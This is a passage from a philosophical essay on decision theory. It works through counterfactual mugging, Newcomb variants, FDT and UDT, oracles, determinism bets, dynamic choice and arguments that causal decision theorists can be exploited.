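He defended it by saying he usually leaves out what agents know about their own decision procedures. An agent who knew that she maximised utility might be able to rule out every act but one, leaving her nothing to compare it with. Leong leaves out this self-knowledge, which allows for an agent who pays after heads and refuses after tails.

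But this is a reason to erase only her knowledge of which act she will choose. She can know that her choices match without knowing what they are, just as someone can know that two sealed letters are copies without reading either. Leong later agreed that an agent could plausibly know that her choices match, and he thought it makes sense for such an agent to treat Omega's prediction as depending on her act.

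The objector also complained that Principle F treats facts that depend on her decision procedure the same as facts that do not. This matters most when she can already see what Omega predicted.

### Testing the independence premise

The objector defended the link by comparing the agent with the players in a twin prisoner's dilemma, who reason in exactly the same way. Suppose one twin sits in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. The colours distinguish the twins but give neither a reason to choose differently, so we should still expect both to cooperate or both to defect. According to the objector, the result of Omega's coin toss is like the colour of the walls.

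A policy can depend on the coin. Someone else suggested that an agent who sees heads could refuse to pay, reasoning that she would have paid after tails, and so collect the full $10,000. Leong replied that an agent who acts on this reasoning after heads would also act on it after tails, so she would refuse both times and Omega would give her nothing. His reply is convincing, but it relies on the similarity between the branches, which she has to ignore under the independence premise when she compares her acts.

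Leong also tried to weaken the link by making the branches less alike, with Omega asking for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. An agent who knows that she decides consistently and would pay $100 cannot automatically infer that she would pay $200. Leong suspected that the agent would then have to consider whole policies.

Asking for an extra $100 after tails does little to weaken the link between the branches. The reward is so much larger than either payment that almost any reason to pay $100 is also a reason to pay $200. The gap between *a* and *b* still has to exceed only one percentage point after heads and two after tails.

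A bigger difference would help Leong more. Suppose Omega asks for $9,000 after tails. Paying after both results leaves the agent with $9,900 after heads and $1,000 after tails, which is still better than refusing after both. But after tails, *a* must now be more than 90 percentage points above *b* for the link to give her a selfish reason to pay. Somebody who refuses to hand over $9,000 might well have handed over $100, so the gap could easily be smaller than that, in which case she would refuse after tails. If she could foresee this, she would have no reason to pay after heads either, and she would end up with nothing either way.

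Leong took a different approach in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma*, where Omega asks for $1 and threatens $1 million of damage. He gives the order of events:

1. Omega tosses a coin.
2. Omega predicts what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, writes this down and seals it in an envelope.
3. Omega explains the rules to the agent and tells her the result of the toss.
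4. Omega asks her whether she will pay $1.
5. She decides.
6. Omega opens the envelope, and does the damage if the prediction was that she would have refused.

One reader said he would refuse because Omega could punish him only through another self who does not exist. Another replied that the prediction is part of the actual situation. He argued that the first reader's way of deciding causes both what he does and what Omega wrote, so having just announced that he would refuse, he should expect Omega to have predicted it. This reply is right that the damage would fall on the actual man, but it does not establish that he should pay. Omega sealed the envelope before asking him, so a follower of CDT could expect the damage and still keep the dollar.

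The refined version is symmetric again, so it loses the feature that Leong had added in response to the objector. Its stakes also mean that paying is now better if *a* exceeds *b* by more than $1/$1,000,000, or one in a million, so almost any tendency for her choices to match gives her a selfish reason to pay. The refined version makes the cost of refusing in both branches more vivid, but it is a poor test of whether she needs to think about policies.

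Another reader observed that Omega bribes the agent in the original problem but uses a threat to extort money from her in the refined one. This reader attributed to Yudkowsky the view that people should pay in response to bribes but not extortion, because paying makes further offers of the same kind more likely. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, the agent cannot discourage Omega, and Omega will never do anything like this again.

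### Logical counterfactuals or conditional probabilities

People who accept that similar decision procedures are linked disagree about how an agent should represent the link. Dai's formula for UDT 1.0 uses the probability of a history *E* *if* the procedure *S* returns the output *Y* on the input *X*. That "if" has two readings:

Σ P(*E* | *S* returns *Y* on *X*) · *U*(*E*)

Σ P(*E* | do(*S* returns *Y* on *X*)) · *U*(*E*)

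On the conditional reading, the agent treats the output as evidence, as in EDT. The other reading uses a logical counterfactual, in which the agent supposes that the procedure returns *Y* and changes only what depends on that output, as CDT does with physical effects. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai favoured something like the conditional reading, whereas FDT uses diagrams like those used for causes and effects.

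If two players in a prisoner's dilemma run exactly the same procedure, both readings recommend cooperating. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) argues that the readings give different advice to more realistic agents, which can only approximate an ideal theory, perhaps by using rules of thumb or by estimating values from random samples. Two agents will probably approximate it in slightly different ways, so both procedures derive from the ideal theory but neither derives from the other. When one agent supposes that its own procedure returns "cooperate", the other agent's output stays the same, so logical counterfactuals favour defecting. On the conditional reading, each output is evidence about the other because the procedures have a common origin, and the agent cooperates if that evidence is strong enough.

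A defender of logical counterfactuals could say that the two agents might happen to use identical procedures. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that the chance of this is too small, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. But how large the chance must be depends on the stakes. In Leong's refined problem, slightly more than one in a million would be enough.

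Another possible repair is for each agent to imagine that it is the ideal theory, since the other agent's approximation depends on that theory. This fails when both agents do it, because each expects the other to cooperate anyway and defects to gain from it.

Leong's two branches involve the same person, with the same habits and rules of thumb after heads as after tails. Small differences between approximations are therefore less of a problem for her than for two agents built by different people. But her inputs still differ, and *S*'s output after heads and its output after tails are separate mathematical facts, so supposing a change in one need not change the other. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* notes the same difficulty in games where the players have different payoffs. It suggests that an agent could choose as if it did not know which player it was, and adopt a rule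 such as "cooperate as player 1, and cooperate as player 2". This restores the link by choosing a whole policy, which is what Leong recommended.

The conditional reading allows for small differences, but it makes the link depend on what the agent believes about herself. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an EDT agent need not think her choice is correlated with Omega's simulation of her, though writers usually assume that she does. If the tickle defence worked here, the correlation would disappear and she would refuse to pay.

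*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a third approach, which avoids logical counterfactuals. Two procedures count as equivalent if relabelling their inputs and outputs turns one into the other. For example, a calculator that always flips the sign of the answer, showing −4 for 2 + 2, is equivalent to an ordinary one. The relabelling can ignore details and need not cover every input. An agent follows CDT unless it finds an equivalence that it can check and profit from. If a predictor simulates the agent, the equivalence is easy to find, and the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor only looks for a gene that correlates 99.9 per cent with taking both boxes, there is no equivalence, because the gene does not vary with the decision. The agent then takes both boxes, although EDT may recommend taking one.

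In Leong's problem, this approach requires the agent to relabel "asked after heads" as "asked after tails" and check whether her answers match. They will match if she responds only to the payoffs, but may not if she has some rule that mentions the coin. Whether the branches are linked therefore depends on how she actually makes decisions. If she cannot tell whether they are linked, she falls back on CDT and refuses to pay.

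Schwarz asks why FDT's followers suppose a mathematical falsehood about their own procedure when they could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which might have been true. This alternative does not settle whether the branches are linked, because the kind of agent who pays when asked after heads may or may not pay after tails, while the kind who pays whenever Omega asks pays after both.

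### Giving the other branch some weight

Leong could see no obvious middle position between caring only about one's own branch and averaging over all of them, but one of his readers sketched one. The agent gives full weight to the point she has reached and everything that may follow it, and a smaller weight to possibilities that her observations have ruled out. The smaller weights could be *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on as she goes further back, where *r* is between 0 and 1. She would then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. The weights have a finite sum even if her history is infinitely long, but the weighted payoffs may not if the payoffs grow too quickly. The reader presented this only as a possible position and did not argue for it.

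Only one such weight matters when there is a single coin toss. Let *w* be the weight of the other branch compared with her own. Even if she treats her two choices as independent, paying in Leong's original problem costs $100 in her own branch and brings $10,000 in the other. She should therefore pay if

*w* × $10,000 > $100

which means if *w* is above 0.01. The same calculation applies to counterfactual mugging. Without a link, an agent who gives the other branch more than 1 per cent of the weight of her own pays in both problems, and one who gives it less refuses in both. So an intermediate weight cannot explain why somebody would pay in Leong's problem and refuse in Nesov's. A link can, because it matters to her own payoff only in Leong's.

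### When knowing that the choices match is not enough

If the agent's choices are linked, Leong's problem proves that she cannot ignore what she would do in the other branch, even if she cares only about the branch she is in. It does not prove that she must evaluate policies, because somebody who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can pay Omega for the same reason. A two-boxer can refuse on the ground that her choice has no causal effect on Omega's prediction.

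If her choices are independent, she refuses after both results and ends up with nothing. But she can reply that no choice open to her would have made her pay after both. After heads, she controls only whether she pays then, and she is in the same position as a prisoner whose partner is a stranger. Leong's conclusion follows only if a single decision can determine both acts. That is also a kind of link, but it does not require the acts to be alike.

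*Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. She gets nothing if a simulation of her, shown the other result, chooses differently. If she holds the simulation's choice fixed and thinks the chance that it is $20 is below one in three, she will choose $10. She will choose $20 if she knows that the choices match, or if she compares whole policies.

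In the colour game, Omega pays only if the agent's answers differ, so an agent who is certain that hers match expects to win nothing. To be sure of winning, she has to choose a whole policy. Problems like this support Leong's conclusion better than his own example does, because in his example the best policy is to do the same thing after either result.

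## Supposing a choice that contradicts a prediction

Whether an agent's choices in two branches are linked depends on what else she may change when she supposes that she chooses differently. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and an infallible predictor makes this hard to ignore. The agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box, which is there only if the predictor foresaw that she would leave the small box behind, and wonders what would happen if she took both. To work this out, she has to combine three claims:

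1. The large box is full.
2. The predictor never errs.
3. She takes both boxes.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The first two imply that she will leave the small box behind, but to decide whether she should, she still has to suppose that she takes both and compare the acts. EDT cannot make this comparison if she is certain of the first two claims. It needs the probability of each outcome given that she takes both boxes, and calculating that means dividing by the probability that she takes both, which is zero. Leong's Principle F requires every fact she knows to stay true in every supposition, so it leaves her no supposition in which she takes both. She has to give something up to compare the acts.

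### Three ways to restore consistency

When a follower of CDT supposes that she takes both boxes, and the opaque box is already full, she supposes that it stays full because her choice cannot change its contents. She therefore also supposes that the predictor has made its first mistake, and taking both pays $1,001,000. She need not believe that the predictor could really be wrong, because she is only supposing the mistake.

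She could instead suppose that the predictor is still accurate and that the large box's contents are different. Philosophers call this backtracking, because she supposes that something earlier was different to fit her act. If she took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen this and left the large box empty, so she would get $1,000. This reasoning requires her to suppose that the large box is empty, even though she can see the money in it.

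On the policy view, "the large box is full" is an input, and she is choosing how to respond to it. The predictor had to work out her response before deciding whether to fill the box, perhaps by imagining her in front of a full one. If she would respond by taking both, the real box is empty and the full one exists only in the predictor's imagination. Neal's simulated chooser was in a similar position, but an updateless agent can reason this way even if she is sure that she is real.

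| What she supposes if she takes both | Taking both pays | Taking only the large box pays | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box stays full and the predictor errs | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | Take both |
| The predictor foresaw her choice and left the box empty | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Take only the large box |
| The predictor only imagined her seeing a full box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Take only the large box |

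Backtracking and the policy view agree here but not in counterfactual mugging. After tails, the agent can pay or refuse without contradicting anything she knows about the coin or Omega. Backtracking therefore gives her no reason to suppose a different result of the toss, so she refuses, whereas on the policy view she pays.

The disagreement would remain if the predictor were right only 99 per cent of the time. The agent could then see a full box and take both boxes without contradiction, but each way of supposing would still lead to the same verdict. An infallible predictor only makes the difference between the three suppositions obvious.

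Ordinary English gives some support to CDT's supposition. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines an agent facing an empty box and a predictor who has been wrong before. The natural answer is that she would get nothing if she took only that box, although a backtracker would say she would get a million. Terry Horgan has pointed out that the backtracking reading can also be correct when the predictor is highly reliable. Schwarz accepts this but thinks the ordinary reading remains available, and is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable. This is evidence about what "if" means, and someone could accept it and still think the agent should use a different supposition when she decides.

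### Two ways to factor the same probabilities

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they are playing different games. Let *y* be the agent's choice in the original problem, where she cannot see into the large box, and let *g* be the predictor's guess. There are two ways to write the joint probability of the choice and the guess:

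P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) · P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) · P(*g*)

Both equations are true of any probabilities, so the disagreement is about which parts the predictor and the agent are each free to set. Wolpert and Benford call someone who reasons with the first equation Fearful, and someone who reasons with the second Realist. Fearful thinks that the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), which is its accuracy, and the agent sets P(*y*). Realist thinks that the predictor sets P(*g*) and the agent sets P(*y* | *g*). Since the agent does not know the guess, she must give each act the same probability whatever the guess was.

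Let *s* be the probability that she takes one box. With a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, Fearful's expected payoff is

$800,000 · *s* + $201,000 · (1 − *s*)

which is highest when *s* is 1. If *q* is the probability that the predictor guessed one box, Realist's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 · *q* + $1,000 · (1 − *s*)

which is highest when *s* is 0, whatever *q* is.

Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games are incompatible. Suppose that the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the predictor is still right 80 per cent of the time about each choice. When the guess is one box, she then takes one box 80 per cent of the time, so her choice is not independent of the guess, although Realist assumed it was. If it were independent, the predictor would guess one box equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, so a predictor who was right about 80 per cent of one-boxers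 would be right about only 20 per cent of two-boxers. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the usual description of Newcomb's problem is incomplete. They think dominance and expected utility no longer conflict once the description specifies one of the games.

Neal replies that the second reading omits the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. He is right that two-boxers do not need this reading. They can grant that the prediction is correlated with the choice but leave that correlation out of their weights. They can therefore accept every probability in Fearful's game and still reject Fearful's advice.

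Wolpert and Benford see an advantage in their solution not depending on controversial ideas such as causality. But Fearful varies P(*y*) while holding P(*g* | *y*) fixed, which in effect treats the guess as responding to the choice. Wolpert and Benford note that conventional game theory could represent this only by having the agent move first, whereas in Newcomb's problem she moves second. The dispute about causes therefore remains, as a dispute about what each player can set.

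They also call the predictor's perfect accuracy a red herring, because the two games are incompatible at almost any level of accuracy. Accuracy still matters to the choice, though. In a longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), Fearful should take one box only if the predictor is accurate enough.

### When an oracle has seen the future

A predictor guesses from evidence that already exists, while an oracle's descriptions of the future are caused by the future events themselves. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such oracles create no new problem for causal decision theory, as long as the agent holds fixed every fact that is causally independent of her choice.

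Suppose that somebody offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. It costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads. The oracle then tells her that the coin will land tails. If she values the bet using the coin's chances, it is worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $50 = $25

so CDT would recommend a bet that she knows she will lose. Gallow blames the use of chances. Betting has no influence on how the coin lands, so if it is going to land tails, it would also land tails if she bet. The bet is therefore worth −$50, and CDT recommends refusing it.

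The rule gives a less comfortable result when she chooses which coin to toss. A black coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads, and a white coin has a two-thirds chance of landing tails. If she tosses the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she tosses the white coin, she neither wins nor loses money. The oracle tells her that the coin she tosses will land tails.

Tossing the black coin loses $90, but this doesn't show that she should toss the white one. If she is going to toss the white coin, the oracle has seen only that coin land, and the black one would still have had a two-thirds chance of heads. Tossing it would have been worth $30 on average. CDT recommends the black coin if she thinks she is less than 25 per cent likely to toss it, and the white coin if she thinks she is more likely than that. Gallow regards this instability as a problem for CDT, but Death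 in Damascus had already raised the same problem.

An oracle can also predict the choice itself. The agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her she will take the $1. Again, three claims cannot all be true: the oracle made this prediction, the oracle is never wrong, and the agent takes the $100. Gallow thinks she should take the $100. If she did, either the oracle would have said something else or it would have been mistaken. She does not need to know which, because neither affects how much money she gets.

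In the transparent boxes case, a follower of CDT has to suppose that the large box would still be full if she chose differently, because her choice did not cause the money to be there. The oracle's words depend on the agent's choice, so the agent need not hold them fixed. Gallow compares the agent to a man who knows that he will oversleep and miss a meeting. The man cannot argue from this knowledge that he has no reason to get up, because he would not have had it if he had got up.

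### Choices that the past has already determined

If the past and the laws of nature together determine everything, an agent's choice can conflict with them just as it can conflict with an infallible prediction. Arif Ahmed devised a bet that depends on this, in which the agent is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and the payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that she would keep it down.

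| Act | Yesterday guaranteed that she keeps it down | Yesterday did not guarantee this |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising her arm is better by $9 in each column, and nothing she does now can change what happened yesterday. The standard versions of CDT therefore recommend raising it. But if she raises her arm, then what happened yesterday did not guarantee that she would keep it down, so she loses $1, whereas she wins $1 if she keeps it down.

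CDT reaches its answer by supposing an act that the past has made impossible. In David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, this means keeping nearly all of the past and allowing a small violation of the laws, which he called a miracle. The agent therefore gives weight to winning $10 through a miracle. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment considers this wishful thinking. He holds fixed all the facts that the decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. On that assumption, raising her arm loses $1, so she should keep it down.

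This rule turns out to combine EDT and CDT. Let *w* be the probability, given that an act is compatible with the unaffected facts, that those facts determine what the agent does. The value of the act is then

*w* × (its evidential value if they do) + (1 − *w*) × (its causal value if they do not)

In Kment's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If she is certain that they do not, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, so she should take both.

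In practice the mixture heavily favours taking one box. Suppose that *w* is the same for both acts. Taking one box is better by $979,000 under determinism and worse by $1,000 without it, so she should take one box if *w* is above about one in a thousand. A two-boxer who accepted Kment's theory would therefore have to be about 99.9% sure that the past does not determine what she does, and few people could be that sure.

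Critics can also object to how suddenly the values change. If an agent believes that the past gave one of her acts a 99.99 per cent chance but did not settle her choice, Kment's theory agrees with CDT. If she became certain that the past settles it, the value of taking both would fall from $501,000 to $11,000. Kment replies that the probabilities he uses jump at the same point, since a past that determines her choice is compatible only with the act she will do. This explains where the jump comes from, but does not make it more plausible that the last hundredth of a per cent should matter so much.

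James Joyce defends CDT by arguing that the agent has no genuine choice if the past has already determined what she will do, and concludes that she should deliberate on the assumption that it has not. Kment objects with another bet. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, while betting against it pays $1 if it is false and loses $1,000,000 if it is true. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone nearly certain of determinism should bet against it, because that bet pays more if determinism is false.

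Kment's rule gives no verdict on taking both transparent boxes if the unaffected facts guarantee that the predictor is right. The agent sees that the large box is full, so she knows that taking both is incompatible with those facts. She cannot evaluate the act on the assumption that it is compatible with them, for the same reason that EDT could not assign the act a value.

### Using the beliefs one will have after acting

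Another proposal keeps CDT's suppositions but applies them to different beliefs. Andy Egan, who devised the example of Mary and the brain lesion, suggests that Mary should evaluate shooting with the beliefs she would have after deciding to shoot. If she would then be 90 per cent sure of missing, shooting is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10, or −8, and she should not shoot.

Egan still wants to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, explains why this is difficult, using a result that Allan Gibbard and William Harper proved in 1978. Write *A* > *S* for the conditional "if the agent did *A*, then *S* would be the case", whose probability is the weight for *S* in their version of CDT. An agent who learns that she has done *A*, and updates her beliefs in the usual way, will give this conditional the probability P(*A* > *S*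 | *A*). By the definition of conditional probability, this is

P(*A* > *S* and *A*) / P(*A*)

Gibbard and Harper assume that if the agent does in fact do *A*, then *A* > *S* is true exactly when *S* is true. For example, if she takes one box and the box is full, then it is true that the box would be full if she took one. "*A* > *S* and *A*" is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as "*S* and *A*", so the expression equals

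P(*S* and *A*) / P(*A*) = P(*S* | *A*)

EDT uses this weight, so a follower of CDT who evaluates each act with the beliefs she would have after doing it will always agree with EDT.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent starts out thinking that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. By her current beliefs, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. But after taking one box she would think it 80 per cent likely that the opaque box was full, and after taking both, 20 per cent likely. If she evaluates each act by the beliefs she would have after it, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, the same values that EDT gives. CDT's supposition separates what an act causes from what it indicates, and using the later beliefs brings back everything the act indicates.

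Fusco proves that the result also holds in Lewis's version of CDT, which replaces definite outcomes with chances. If the agent does toss a coin, the chance that heads would have is the chance that heads does have, so the conditional drops out as before. The proof still assumes that when an act is done, what would happen if it were done is what does happen. Some philosophers reject this assumption, but Gallow defends it and uses it in his treatment of the black and white coins.

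Fusco suggests that a causal decision theorist could treat Egan's proposal as EDT in disguise and reject it for the same reasons. She prefers to deny that people revise their beliefs about these conditionals by ordinary updating. People do not seem to update that way with sentences like "it might rain". Someone who accepts that sentence gives rain a probability above zero but has not learned a fact to update on in the usual way. If sentences about what the chances would be work similarly, Egan's argument fails at the step from present beliefs to later ones.

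### Supposing mathematical falsehoods

FDT takes the third way out of the inconsistency. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, an agent who is sure that she follows FDT asks what would be true if FDT recommended taking both boxes. They treat FDT as a mathematical function that has a definite output for each problem. If its output here is "take one", then supposing that it is "take both" is like supposing that 7 is even.

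Schwarz thinks that nobody has a good account of such suppositions. Mathematicians do sometimes suppose a falsehood to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime number. They then accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, it would follow both that the large box was empty and that it was full. The agent's probabilities would also be incoherent, because she would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something it rules out.

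It is also unclear how much else should change when we suppose a different choice. FDT's output is not an event at a particular time and place, so supposing a different output affects everyone who has ever followed the theory. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather exist unhappily than not at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed. FDT therefore recommends having children, although nothing he decides now can affect whether he was born.

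If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's procedure, a defender of FDT can give the limited answer that supposing a different choice means changing the procedure's output and whatever copies it, and leaving the rest alone. This handles most of the standard examples but is not a general rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that finding one is the main open question for their theory. Demski's way of describing decision problems avoids the difficulty by comparing what happens when different procedures face the same process. One procedure takes both boxes and another takes one, so we need not suppose anything false about either. This helps somebody designing an agent, but an agent who already knows which procedure she follows would still have to suppose that she follows a different one.

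### Treating the predictor as another player

The pragmatic version of FDT does not need such suppositions. It also offers a way to understand predictors that respond to what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise: they are in effect other players in a game.

The example is a problem called Bomb, in which an agent must go left or right. Going right is safe but costs $100. Going left is free, but the predictor plants a bomb there if it expects her to go right. She finds a note from the predictor saying that it expected her to go right and has planted the bomb. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. CDT recommends going right, because losing $100 is better than dying. FDT recommends going left, because someone who would go left even after reading the note will almost never find a bomb there.

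Going left looks less bizarre if we replace the predictor with a criminal who encrypts companies' data and demands $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay wastes effort and attracts the police, so the criminal predicts how each company would respond and attacks only those he expects to pay. A company that would refuse almost always escapes attack. If the criminal misjudges it, the company loses its data, but its policy of refusing saves money in nearly every other case. Players in ordinary games often accept such a trade.

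Before making its decision, the predictor must have worked out what she would do on reading the note, or the note would not be reliable evidence about the bomb. She can therefore suppose that she goes left without contradicting the rules of the problem, and on that supposition she would almost certainly never have received the note.

Game theorists have long disagreed about whether a player should carry out a threat that no longer benefits her, so calling the predictor a player does not settle what she should do. The comparison also gives the predictor a motive. The criminal loses something when a company refuses, but the predictor in Bomb has nothing to lose. CDT also recommends committing in advance, as it does in counterfactual mugging, so the theories disagree only about a company that first considers the question after its data is gone.

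## Whether choosing case by case can be exploited

A company that treats each ransom demand as a fresh decision will pay, and criminals who expect this can profit from it. Several arguments against decision theories similarly describe an agent who does what seems best at each moment and ends up with less money than she could have had. To weigh these arguments, we first need to see how separate choices combine into a plan.

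### Two premises about decision trees

A decision tree sets out an agent's choices and the surrounding chance events in the order in which they happen. We can turn the first pair of Allais's gambles into a small tree by letting the agent learn something before she chooses:

- One of tickets 12–100 wins (89 per cent). The agent gets $1 million and has nothing to decide.
- One of tickets 1–11 wins (11 per cent). The agent chooses between:
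  - $1 million for certain
  - a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing

Planning to take the certain million amounts to gamble 1, and planning to take the risk amounts to gamble 2. In a second tree, tickets 12–100 pay nothing, so the same two plans amount to gambles 3 and 4. If one of the first eleven tickets wins, the agent has the same options in both trees.

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that she must therefore make the same plan in both. He called his principle consequentialism, which in decision theory means judging an act only by its possible consequences, as *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* explains. One part of the principle is separability, which means that when the agent reaches her choice, she considers only what can still happen. The other part is Hammond's claim, quoted by McClennen (1990) in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, that if two trees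 offer the same consequences, behaviour in them must have the same consequences too. So an agent who moves through a tree step by step must end up with the gamble she would have picked from a list of plans beforehand.

Separability ensures that she makes the same choice in both trees once one of the first eleven tickets has won. By the claim about equivalent trees, that choice determines which plans she prefers. If she takes the certain million, she must favour gambles 1 and 3, and if she takes the risk, gambles 2 and 4. She therefore cannot favour 1 and 4, as most people do. The same reasoning works whatever tickets 12–100 pay, which gives Savage's P2. In later work, Hammond presents his requirement as a way of avoiding consequences the agent would regret. He proves that preferences meet it only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both the independence axiom and a form of the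 sure-thing principle.

McClennen stops the argument by rejecting separability, as the economist Mark Machina did in 1989. On their view, an agent may carry out her earlier plan even if she would now choose differently. If Rhoda, the risk-averse agent, is resolute in this way, she takes the certain million in the first tree and the risk in the second. Her remaining options are the same in both trees, but the plan she is completing guaranteed her a million from the start only in the first.

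Sophisticated agents keep separability and reject the claim about equivalent trees. If Rhoda were sophisticated, she would take the risk in both trees, although in the first she would pay before the draw to commit herself to the certain million. Briggs criticised this kind of behaviour.

An intermediate position is possible. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) examines which alternatives to expected utility theory let an agent work backwards through one particular decision tree and still carry out her original plan. Rank-dependent theories, which resemble Buchak's, allow this only if they depart from expected utility at one stage at most.

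The usual reason for accepting separability is that agents who violate it can do badly by their own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that this reason fails if an agent's attitude to a whole gamble is one of her ends in its own right. If Rhoda values a guarantee for its own sake, she may be giving up a bonus in exchange for something she wants.

Hammond's argument, like Savage's derivation of separability, does not apply when a predictor responds to the agent's whole policy, as in counterfactual mugging. But in the next two examples, the predictor has finished before the agent's first choice, so a follower of CDT can treat the prediction like a ticket somebody has already drawn.

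### Newcomb insurance

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem often tell those who take one, "You could have done better." Arif Ahmed devised a two-stage problem to turn this remark against CDT. Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, explains the principle behind the remark: an option is irrational if the agent knows that, in her situation, some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed thinks that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences of choices.

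In his problem, the clear box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Before opening the box, she must bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it was not. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 if it was and loses $25 if it was not. These are her total winnings:

| Plan | Predicted: opaque box only | Predicted: both boxes |
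|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. Once the agent has taken her boxes, betting that the prediction was right is worth

0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5

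and the opposite bet loses $5 on average, so CDT and EDT both recommend betting that the prediction was right. A follower of CDT who foresees this bet takes one box if she thinks the predictor probably expected that, and both boxes otherwise. Either way, she passes up $50. If she takes both boxes, she gets $25 for certain, although taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong would have brought $75 for certain. If she takes one box, she follows the plan in the top row, which is $50 worse than the bottom row in each column.

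EDT also recommends the plan in the top row, because it is worth $85 on average. Ahmed accepts that this plan is open to the same criticism. He aims only to show that CDT is open to it too, so the criticism is no reason to prefer CDT.

Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only the option in front of her, and controls a sequence only through its individual choices. On this view, we should evaluate the rationality of each choice, and a sequence is rational if its choices are. When the agent takes her boxes, she cannot also place a bet that she will later see is bad. This reply is consistent, but it makes "you could have done better" less persuasive. That remark seemed convincing because it appealed to missed opportunities like this one, where the agent could have taken every step towards the extra $50.

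Neal argues that nobody could stage Newcomb insurance without simulating the chooser's thoughts. Someone who picks a whole plan will rule out the two dominated plans, leaving the two that bet against the prediction. She should then take both boxes if she thinks the predictor expected one, and one box if she thinks the predictor expected both. But this advice is unstable, as in Death in Damascus, so she keeps changing her mind.

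Neal imagines a display that shows her current choice, a button that switches it, and a deadline at an unknown moment in the last ten minutes. She would press the button again and again. Her final choice would depend on exactly when she pressed it, which a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could affect. A predictor cannot predict her choice by sorting people into categories. If her choice is effectively a coin toss, the predictor will be right only half the time, so a bet that the prediction was right is a bad one.

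If the predictor simulates her instead, she may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the prediction. Neal calculates that the best plan under CDT is then to take one box and bet that the prediction was right, which earns her close to $125. This plan is also best under EDT, and no other plan now dominates it. But Neal doubts that a simulation could accurately follow such unstable deliberation, because tiny errors could grow.

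Neal's argument is convincing for people who choose between whole plans. Someone who foresees that she will bet on the prediction being right does not have the same trouble, because leaning towards one choice of boxes makes her more confident in it. Neal doubts that her first impressions should settle her choice. But she could be irrational and still be easy to predict, so a predictor who accepted only people like her might be able to set up the problem after all.

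### The two-box seller

Newcomb insurance leaves a follower of CDT with less than she could have had, but she doesn't necessarily lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which a buyer who follows CDT accepts an offer that loses him money on average. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

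Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if she was wrong. His expected result is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT recommends buying neither box, which costs nothing.

CDT uses the buyer's probabilities from before he chooses. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first or second box, and *p*₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The chance of money in each box is then

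P(money in the first box) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in the second box) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + *p*₀. At least one of them must be 50 per cent or more, and buying that box has a causal value of at least

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

CDT therefore never recommends buying neither box.

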